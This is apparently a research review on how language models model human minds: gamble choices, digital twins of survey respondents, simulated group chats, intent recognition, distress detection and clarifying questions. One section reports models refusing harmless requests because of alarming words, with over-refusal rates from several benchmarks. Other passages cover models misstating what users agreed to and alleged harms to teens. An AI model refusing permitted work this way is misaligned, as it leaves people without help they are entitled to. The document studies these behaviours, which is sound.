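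Models without reasoning training weren't very humanlike either. Their choices shifted a lot when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described a gain as an avoided loss. People's choices shifted less, and in this respect people were more like the reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open model with and without training in mathematical reasoning, and this training seemed to be what made models follow expected value. Larger models tended to follow it more closely than smaller ones, but they also tended to resemble people more. Bini and colleagues likewise found that models' answers about gambles became more humanlike as models got larger.

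Older models could calculate expected value but did not always act on it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) examined 13,538 answers in which a model had passed over the option with the higher expected value. Most of the models had nearly always calculated that value and rarely made mistakes, but older ones then gave more weight to the story around the gamble, while newer ones act on the calculation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that switching on a model's reasoning made its choices follow expected value more closely.

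Reasoning models don't treat every choice as a calculation. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT-5.4, chose between standard and premium versions of products such as a chef's knife. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as something routine, and neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced this effect. A model can compute the expected value of a gamble, but nothing in these prompts settles whether a better knife is worth the money.

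This effect runs in the same direction as in people, but it may have a different cause. In the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues tested, thinking of a purchase as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both changes. Sun and colleagues compared the models with this theory and earlier findings about people, but didn't run new tests on people.

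All of these studies measured what models choose for themselves, not what they predict others will choose. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two were similar. GPT-4o's own step-by-step choices correlated with expected value at .93, almost the same correlation as for its predictions about people. A newer model could in principle choose by expected value and still correctly predict that people don't.

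There is some evidence that newer models do have information about how people's choices vary. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models against records of real people playing economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. They first asked each model many times for its opening move and compared the spread of its answers with people's. They measured the mismatch as the average distance the model's answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 100, to match the human ones. They then asked each model for the whole spread at once, as the percentage of people who would make each move.

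| | Mismatch when asked for one move at a time | When asked for the whole spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |

These models were much better at describing how a crowd plays than at playing like one. In the number-guessing game, GPT-5.4 and another version of GPT-5.6 had the same mismatch, 35.5, when asked for one move at a time. A model that always answered 0, the theoretical answer, would have a mismatch equal to the average human guess. Since 35 is a typical average for students, both models may have been answering 0.

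Knowing how a crowd plays doesn't guarantee good play against it. When the models tried to win the number-guessing game against recorded players, the best models, including the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1, won 17% of sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. Huang and colleagues don't give a win rate for people, so it is hard to tell whether 17% is good. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) is more favorable to reasoning models, which it found capable of outperforming people in strategic games.

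### Training on human choices

If the error comes from training, more training might remove it. Liu and colleagues mention that Binz and Schulz trained a language model on the choices13k gambles in 2023, and that it then predicted people's choices about as well as simpler programs trained on the same data. So a language model can learn how people choose between such gambles when given thousands of examples.

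Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious attempt in *Centaur*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments, aiming for one model that could predict behavior in any of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well on held-out data from Psych-101 but questions whether reproducing people's behavior is a sign of thinking as they do. It also argues that nobody can judge such a model's scores without examining its training data. A model trained on thousands of answers to one kind of task may have learned little about people beyond that task.

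In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) found that a small model trained on arithmetic predicted people's choices between gambles better than many traditional psychological theories. Accurate predictions of people's choices are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned about minds.

Huang and colleagues tested Centaur on their own games and surveys. Out of 20 models, it ranked second at matching the spread of a population's answers but 18th at predicting individuals. The leading general-purpose models came closer to the average person, but their answers varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's, compared with 93% for Centaur.

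These two goals partly conflict. Suppose a third of people give a stranger nothing, a third give $25 and a third give $50. A model that always predicts $25 will be off by about $17 on average. A model that draws its answers at random from the true distribution will be off by about $22, even though it describes the population perfectly. Unless a model has useful information about the individual, varying its answers as people do makes its predictions of each person's choice less accurate. Centaur's low rank may therefore reflect the scoring as well as a weakness in the model.

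Huang and colleagues then trained two general-purpose models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers. None of the people in the training data appeared in the test. The models became 46% to 63% better at matching populations, but only 4% to 12% better at predicting individuals.

The training, then, mostly taught how people in general behave. GPT-4o got this wrong about gambles, so additional training can probably correct much of the excess rationality, at least for the kinds of choices that training covers. Predicting one person's choice also requires information about that person. Before the extra training, the best model missed a player's next move by about 18 points out of 100 when it had seen the player's earlier rounds. When it had seen only the player's moves in other games, the best model missed by about 25.

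## Simulating particular people

A *digital twin* is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Most twins need no extra training. A researcher puts the person's data, such as earlier survey answers or an interview transcript, into the prompt and adds a new question. The real person answers the same question, and the researcher compares the two answers.

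Some companies already sell digital twins of people to replace survey participants. Researchers have reported both very good and very poor results for these twins, and much of the disagreement comes from how they score them.

### Three scores that can disagree

Suppose four people rate how much they trust their neighbors, from 1 to 7, and twins predict their ratings. A common measure of *accuracy* for each rating is

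1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

The range is 6, so a twin that is one point off scores 83%. *Correlation* measures whether people with higher ratings have twins with higher ratings. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by the standard deviation of the people's answers.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
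| Real answers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | | | |
| Everyone gets the average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 83% | none | 0 |
| Everyone is one point too high | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 83% | 1 | 1 |
| Right answers, wrong people | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 0 | 1 |

Predicting the average for everyone is as accurate as guessing one point too high, but it doesn't show who trusts their neighbors most. The twins in the last row reproduce the mix of answers exactly, so they would work for a chart of public opinion, but they can't be used to predict what Ana thinks.

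People don't always answer a survey the same way twice, so researchers often have them take it two times and divide the accuracy of a person's digital twin (the model simulating them) by that person's consistency. If a twin matches 69% of someone's answers, and that person repeats 81% of them two weeks later, the twin scores 85%.

### An encouraging result and a discouraging one

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans. Each participant spent two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script written by sociologists and covered topics ranging from their life story to their views on policing. GPT-4o then received the whole transcript and, as that participant, answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behavior.

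Twins that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, 14 points lower than twins that received the full interview transcript. Twins that received a random fifth of the transcript scored 79%. In five economic games played for real money, the interviews did not make the predictions more accurate.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results. They used 1,784 people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. These people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions with different amounts of information:

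| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.9% | .00 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 73.4% | .08 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | .15 |
| Model given the person's 500 answers | 74.8% | .20 |

The full record made twins only 1.4 points more accurate than a generic model, and not significantly more accurate than demographics alone did. It helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation was still only .20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation was .23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero.

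### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people.

*Insufficient individuation* means that the twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.25 away from the person's, but only 0.18 away from the generic model's.

*Stereotyping* means relying too heavily on demographics. The answers of twins with the full record differed by only 0.13 from those of twins with demographics alone. This small gap is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because both kinds of twin run on the same model, which would keep their answers close even without stereotypes. The full record sometimes helped a lot. For participants' ratings of how much they felt a lack of control, it raised the correlation from .11 to .56, although accuracy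 rose by less than two points.

*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups than others. They did better for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. A company that tested a product on these twins might therefore learn less about its poorer customers.

*Ideological bias* means the twins' answers lean in a consistent direction. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, more willing to pay taxes for health care, and more likely to believe that others can be trusted.

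*Hyper-rationality* means that twins' answers reflect more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they simulate, much like GPT-4o's predictions of choices between gambles. But results were mixed for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. Twins did not show it in a newly designed test but showed it strongly in a classic published one, probably because the model's training data described the original. Famous experiments are therefore a poor way to check whether twins share human biases.

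Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found more cases of hyper-rationality. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their estimates toward it. Twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, twins run on five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Depending on the model, twins reproduced 5 to 11 of the 16 effects the researchers looked for.

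### Competing with the average answer

Both headline results can be true, because a model can score well on accuracy without telling people apart. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the twins with a simple baseline, which predicted that each person would give the average of other people's answers to the same question.

| Data | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer |
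|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| The survey behind those twins | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| A US survey from the 2016 election | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% |

The average scored higher than the twins every time. In the second row, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%. A score of 85% therefore doesn't show that a twin has captured anything particular about a person. The average is a useful baseline for judging twins, but it isn't a practical substitute for them because someone has to ask other people the question first.

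Ahn and colleagues didn't test the twins built from interviews, some of which would probably be more accurate than predicting that everyone is average. Park and colleagues revised their study in late 2026, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and giving it both the interviews and survey answers. On five personality traits, each scored from 1 to 5, these twins were off by 0.47 points on average, compared with 0.65 for predicting that everyone is average. In the economic games, no type of twin was clearly more accurate than that prediction.

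A short calculation explains how twins can contain real information and still lose to the average. Suppose their average answer is exactly right. If *r* is their correlation with people and *s* is their spread, their squared error, relative to giving everyone the average, is

1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

For the most accurate twins in Peng and colleagues' studies, *r* was about .23 and *s* about .63. This gives 1.11, or 11% more error than the average answer. Error is lowest when *s* equals *r*, which here would make it about 5% less than the average answer's. The twins' answers therefore varied too little to resemble a real population's, but their spread was still almost three times what would minimize error, given how little they captured about each person. Reducing the spread would improve the predictions but make the simulated population even less realistic.

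Extra training can have the opposite effect. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers. But Ahn and colleagues found that the trained model captured less than half as much of how individuals differ on particular questions as it did before this training. It gave more varied answers but more often assigned them to the wrong people, as in the last row of the example with Ana.

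### Whether more personal data helps

More data helps, though how much depends on the question. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation around the average answer the twins explained. In Peng and colleagues' studies, a model given no information about the person explained 0.1% of this variation, compared with 2.2% when given demographics and 4.4% when given the full record.

Perfect prediction is impossible because some of the variation in people's answers is random. In the earlier survey, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question. Someone might be typical in most ways but feel strongly about one policy. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58% of these question-specific differences, while the twins recovered about 10%.

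The twins also seem to have missed information in their data. Using the same records, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 9% of the variation in the new studies, about twice as much as the twins did. However, ridge regression had the advantage of being able to learn from other people's answers to each question.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got far better results from a German household survey. They gave three freely available models up to 766 facts and answers about each of 500 people, then tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Giving the models the full record instead of only basic demographics raised accuracy by about 5 points on average and correlation by about .22. The best correlation was .59, three times Peng and colleagues' figure, and two of the three models gave answers with about the right spread.

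Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey reveals more about individuals. The choice of test questions probably matters too. They picked their test questions at random from the survey, which is largely about jobs, housing, migration and family, so a person's other answers often narrow down the answer being predicted. If someone says they retired in 2015, their answer about working hours isn't hard to predict. Peng and colleagues' participants answered questions about new situations, where their old answers gave fewer clues.

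Other results suggest that relevance matters more than volume. Zhang and Ma found that twins predicted personality almost as well from the most relevant answers as from the full record. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, twins captured over 13 percentage points of the variation in people's support for policies, but only 0.4 points on questions outside that task. Park and colleagues report that their interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten, even though they had removed 27 questions that closely matched the interview script. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

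Their revised study is the best evidence that rich data can reduce the distortions as well:

| | Twins given demographics | Twins given interviews and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | .57 | .38 | .26 |
| Size of effects in five experiments | 8.2 times too large | 4.9 times too large | 1 |

Twins given only demographics matched a generic model more often (75%) than the person they represented (61%). Adding the interviews and surveys reversed this, with twins matching the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%. The gaps in accuracy by education and income also narrowed, but the twins remained just as hyper-rational in the economic games. An experiment planned from effects 4.9 times too large would have far too few participants. Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that sells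 simulations of people, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Replacing participants

Suppose a study needs 1,000 people and recruits only 900. Twins could fill the gap if they predicted how the missing people would have differed from others in the same experimental group. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between twins and people within a group, then even with unlimited twins, the share of human participants the study still needs is

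1 − ρ²

A study would need 10% fewer people if ρ were about .32. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured ρ in 12 experiments, using twins built from the same 500-question survey. The median was .028, which would reduce the number of people needed by less than 0.1%. The highest was .26, which would reduce it by about 7%.

Twins did poorly on this measure even when they reproduced an experiment's overall result. In a test of whether the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. But the correlation between individuals and their twins was .003, so the twins' choices gave almost no indication of who would be unusually cautious or bold.

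Wang and colleagues also tried an easier case, a study of attitudes between US political parties, where knowing someone's party should help. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 came closer to the overall results than older ones, but the largest possible gain in precision was only about 7%.

### Groups that agree too much

Some researchers simulate groups by having several copies of a model talk to each other in different roles. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) ran such conversations with eight models and compared them with chats between people. Some of the characters came from an existing collection of short profiles and the models invented the others, but none was a copy of a real person.

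The simulated conversations were more positive and repetitive than the human ones, with fewer words expressing disagreement. They also tended to stay on the first topic that came up. OpenAI's o3 came closest to people, and its tone did not differ significantly from that of one of the two collections of human chats. With a small Llama model, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five members. Bian and colleagues warn that a simulation of a health crisis could show everyone calmly discussing it while real people were panic buying.

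The human chats were between paid strangers with nothing at stake, who were probably more polite than people in a real dispute, so the gap could be larger for the arguments researchers most want to simulate. Training may be part of the cause. In two large collections of rated responses of the kind used to train models, the higher-rated responses were more positive. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether a model trained without such ratings would argue more.

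The invented characters were also unusually privileged. Between 27% and 62% of them were professionals, depending on the model, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm and unskilled workers make up 40% of the real workforce but were at most 6% of the characters. Books mention professionals far more often than farm workers, which may explain the difference. The comparison is strict, though, because people in a real chatroom wouldn't match the world's workforce either.

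### How people do at the same task

In Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy*, Joon Sung Park likens a twin to a good friend or a therapist predicting how someone would answer. His study didn't test this, because it compared twins with people's own repeated answers rather than with a friend's guesses. Relatives who predicted a patient's treatment wishes were right 68% of the time, and the interview twins scored 69%, but the questions were too different for the similarity to mean much. In a fair test, a friend, a spouse and a stranger would fill in the same survey on the person's behalf. The test would also compare their answers with the average answers, because a friend can score well just by knowing what most people say.

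Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, to predict the average results of five of their experiments. The real effect on people fell within the margin of error of the experts' predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins did so in only two. Experts who can predict how people will react on average may therefore still fail to predict how the twins will.

When judging others, people tend to start from their own view and adjust too little, while digital twins stay too close to the model's usual answer. With many human judges, some of these errors should cancel out because the judges have different views. A thousand twins run on one model share the same starting point, so adding more doesn't remove this error.

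People and digital twins stereotype in partly similar ways. In the study of US parties that Wang and colleagues used, Democrats and Republicans each thought the other side was about twice as negative toward them as it said it was. In twins given only demographics, attitudes followed ideology about twice as closely as they do in people, which also exaggerates what politics reveals about a person. But the partisans expected too much hostility, while Peng and colleagues' twins were too trusting and generous.

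Asking the person helps both humans and machines. In the experiments on perspective taking, conversation made people more accurate, but imagining the other person's view did not. Digital twins given only a short self-description matched a demographic stereotype more often than they matched the person, by about 16 percentage points. With a two-hour interview and survey answers, they matched the person more often than the stereotype, by about 4 points.

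## Recognizing intent in real conversations

The stories in most theory-of-mind tests contain the information a reader needs to answer the questions, and the researchers know the right answers. Real requests often leave out needed information. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a short summary for Friday" may not mention who will read it. People also hide their purposes, out of kindness, embarrassment or a wish to do harm. Usually nobody records what the speaker meant, so both sides can fail to notice a misunderstanding.

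### Missing information and mistaken inference

A listener can misjudge a speaker because an important fact never came up, or because the listener drew the wrong conclusion from facts that did. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, ran a comparison at Tufts University that helps separate these causes. They used recordings of pairs of people doing a search task, in which a "searcher" walked around a building looking for colored boxes while a "director" elsewhere gave spoken instructions from a faulty map.

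The six conversations contained 1,142 remarks. For each remark, three language models recorded any change in what the teammates believed, wanted or had committed to do. Two students did the same from the dialogue alone. People who also had video from the searcher's head camera produced the answer key. The published counts of differences from that key add up to:

| | Contradictory beliefs | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | All differences per remark |
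|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, dialogue only | 958 | 383 | 233 | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 181 | 394 | 645 | 1.1 |
| Gemma (small) | 813 | 1 | 446 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 931 | 930 | 1,510 | 3.0 |

An unsupported belief is one added without any basis in the evidence, such as a new goal for the searcher when the answer key has none. Missing video doesn't explain these errors well, and people made far fewer of them than any model did. But people did make many contradictions and omissions, which suggests that the dialogue often left out information a listener needed.

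The totals show more errors for people than for two of the models, but a language model did the counting, and Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked its work by hand only for the first conversation. In that conversation, only 52% of the errors it reported in the people's records were real, compared with 73% to 88% for the models' records. People made 98 confirmed errors there, fewer than Gemma (147), o3-mini (155) and Claude (383). This comparison covers only one conversation and leaves out any errors the counting model missed. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also didn't count the two causes separately, which would require marking the entries in the answer key that a listener could have worked out from the dialogue.

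Sometimes the missing information is visible but not spoken. In *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 403 videos of people talking to a tabletop robot. In one, the robot asks whether the user is ready, the user leaves the room, and the robot starts its face recognition anyway. Lee and colleagues also tested 18 models on tasks such as spotting and explaining the robot's mistakes. No model did well on every task, and people did substantially better.

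A system can also misread someone who has given it enough information. In the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a program that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to classmates with shared interests. In their example, a student writes, "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul," and SAMI takes Seoul as the student's current location and recommends classmates on that basis. Few human readers would make this mistake, because the student mentions Seoul only as a birthplace. Kim and colleagues designed a version that can trace such an error to the step that caused it, correct the record and explain the change to the student.

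### White lies

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand lies that people tell to be kind. In one of its 100 conversations, Jamey tells Marithza that he prefers casual places to upscale restaurants. Pearl, who missed this, later suggests trying a new Italian restaurant at the weekend, and Jamey replies that he has to work. In separate questions, the model has to explain why he said this (he wanted to decline without making Pearl feel bad about her choice) and list everyone who knows whether it is true.

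| | Why did the speaker say it? | Who knows whether it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 7% |

The human scores come from 12 people who read 15 of the conversations, so they are approximate, but the gaps are large. Both models reasoned step by step, which seems to have hurt GPT-4o on the second question. For lies told to get out of a social plan, it scored 36% without this reasoning and 14% with it.

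The first question was multiple choice. When the models had to explain the motive in their own words, DeepSeek's score fell to between 26% and 36%, depending on the scoring method, and GPT-4o's fell to between 17% and 27%. These lower scores are probably a better guide to real use, because users rarely give a chatbot a list of possible motives. People didn't take this version, so there are no human scores to compare them with.

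DeepSeek also relied heavily on open contradictions. It recognized 79% of false statements when the conversation revealed the truth, but only 35% when it had to infer the lie from the speaker's motive. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 79% to 61%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

When a person's unstated purpose might be harmful, a system can refuse a harmless request because the wording sounds dangerous, or miss a danger that the person only hints at.

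A question about how to "kill" something may be about a frozen computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers evidence that a model can learn to react to the word instead of the request. The researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, they added an explicit refusal only to replies to requests containing one chosen word, such as "drug" or "shoot". Each version became less willing to help with harmless requests containing its word, while its answers to other harmless requests hardly changed.

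How often models refuse depends heavily on what people ask. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three models that anyone can download refused 2.3% to 4.3% of 100,000 real prompts drawn at random from a filtered collection of chatbot conversations. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of *mistaken* refusals was probably lower.

Rates are much higher on requests chosen to be difficult. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 failed to help with 23.6% of a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. A separate filter blocked 17.4% and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so most of these failures came from the filter rather than the model's judgment. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test using biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless ones, though there were only 12 of these,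 each tried five times. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of the full set, which also included riskier prompts. But framing the same prompts differently raised the refusal rate of Amazon's model from 0.6% to 86.7%.

A refusal doesn't always mean a model has misjudged the person. A company may decide that its model should avoid a whole topic because it can't tell the few dangerous users from the rest. We would need to know how often people refuse the same requests before calling these errors unlike human ones, though a technician is very unlikely to be alarmed by a question about killing a frozen program.

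### Distress that people only hint at

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested for the opposite mistake. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with criteria for a good reply. The median model met 83% of the criteria for recognizing the person's distress, the best met 93%, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20%.

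In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing distress, it still left out at least one source of help or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. Most of these replies were incomplete or generic rather than useless. In 5.5% of a sample of 200 such conversations, the model offered no route to human help.

This resembles the gap between inferring that Mary can't see the mold and predicting what she will do, but it may have a different cause. Rein and colleagues showed models their own inadequate replies next to better ones. When told the criterion, the models could usually pick out the reply that met it, but when asked only which message was better, they tended to choose their own. Much of the gap may therefore come from the models applying a different standard for what a good reply contains.

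Reference replies prepared by clinicians met 98.7% of all the criteria, compared with 71.4% for the median model. The clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote, so this isn't a fair comparison between models and people. When three of the clinicians scored the same replies, they agreed less about recognition (75% of the time) than about anything else. Some may have wanted the reply to name the problem, while others accepted one that acted on it without naming it.

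Indirect signs seem harder for models to recognize. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that models' replies improved 66% to 68% of simulated scenarios about depression and anorexia, in which people tended to describe their symptoms openly. The rate was only 31% to 35% in scenarios about psychosis and violence toward others, in which the danger mostly had to be inferred from behavior. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so indirectness may not explain the whole gap.

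A system that is more sensitive to hints will usually raise more false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a hidden crisis, and a detector catches 90% of these but flags 2% of the others. It will catch 90 crises, miss 10, and wrongly flag 1,998 other conversations, so about 96% of its warnings will be false. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a therapy chatbot, treats both mistakes as serious, since a false alarm can upset someone who is already struggling.

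A poorly targeted filter can make both mistakes at once. Rein and colleagues found that one model's service returned no response in 34% of conversations where a person became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Clinicians have the same problem, but they can ask questions. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes how they use structured assessments to judge risk, which can rise and fall within one conversation. Chatbots seem to ask fewer questions. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI replies to people expressing suicidal thoughts scored higher on empathy than replies from human peers, but contained fewer clarifying questions.

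### Guessing instead of asking

Language models can also recognize that an ordinary question is ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. "Who played Annie?" has at least three answers, because there are film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

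The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than this suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie think training may discourage clarifying questions, since raters tend to reward answers that look helpful. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) points to another possible cause. A model with information about only one *Annie* cannot detect that the question is ambiguous.

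Newer models ask more, but the rates vary widely:

- In office tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). Each model had a tool for asking the user.
- *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested models that operate a computer for a user. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 12% of the time. No other model exceeded 5%.

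Asking the user a question helps only if the question is good. Of the 609 questions that models asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Training can improve the decision to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when it would be useful. The agent asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear instructions.

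People also guess at what an ambiguous instruction means. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined a task in which one person tells another what to build. When an instruction mentioned "the previous one", which could mean two things, the builder guessed wrong, fixed the mistake and then asked, "like that?" A language model given the same instruction asked which of the two the speaker meant. The researchers found only one case in which a human builder asked a question near an ambiguity of this kind.

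Guessing is sensible when the other person is watching and a mistake is easy to undo. It is riskier when a model works alone for an hour or writes a long answer that the user won't check closely. Asking few questions is therefore a problem mainly when the user can't easily see the guess.

### Misreadings that persist

People catch many wrong guesses through *repair*, the linguistic term for how speakers fix problems of hearing or understanding. A listener may ask "Who?", or a speaker may realize from a reply that the listener misunderstood and say "No, I meant the other one." *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

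Language models often build on an early misreading. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared requests given all at once with the same requests revealed a piece at a time. When details came gradually, models tended to answer before they had enough information, then relied too much on their own wrong answers as new details arrived. Performance fell by about 30%.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the users in that experiment were simulated and never corrected the model's assumptions. A real user might have said "No, I meant..." after the first wrong answer. The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's messages to make the intent clearer, so the models could often do the task once they understood it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites evidence that models struggle to correct themselves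 without help but can often fix an error when told where it is.

Given this objection, the 30% figure is a poor estimate for real conversations, but models still differ from people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reports that earlier information interferes with remembering later updates much more in models than in people.

Repair also depends on the user. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy* describes an experiment in which people talked with a program, either by text or through a person who spoke its words. They started fewer repairs in text, and fewer still when they knew a machine had produced the words. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) adds that a model may misstate something from earlier in the conversation as if both sides had already agreed on it. The user then has little reason to object.

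In logs of real conversations, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that users were three times as likely as models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. Part of this difference comes from their roles, since the user is the one who wants something. Conversations between people are a better comparison, though they have failures too. In 70 technical support chats, *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2025) found that between 19% and 31% of requests for conversational repair went unanswered, depending on how much progress the conversation made.

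### Complaints and lawsuits

Some of the most serious claims about chatbots misjudging people come from lawsuits. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people harm themselves or others. These allegations have not been proven. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may predate August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states answer that the current version isn't clearly safer.

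Even if every allegation is true, the lawsuits may not reveal what went wrong. ChatGPT might have missed a user's purpose, or recognized it and responded badly. In some cases there may have been little to recognize. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an earlier state investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in violent crimes. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had given only factual answers available from public sources. To judge that defense, we would need to know what else the users had written and whether a careful person would have seen a warning in it.

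Complaints also can't show how often errors occur. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and receives 50 complaints about misread intent. If users report one error in 100, there were 5,000 errors, a rate of 0.05%. If they report one in 10,000, there were 500,000, a rate of 5%. Lawyers and journalists also look for the worst incidents, which may be nothing like the usual ones.

SAMI's records have the same limitation on a smaller scale. Across ten semesters and more than 11,000 users, students often asked for corrections, but some had moved or changed their interests. Other students may never have noticed that SAMI had their location wrong.

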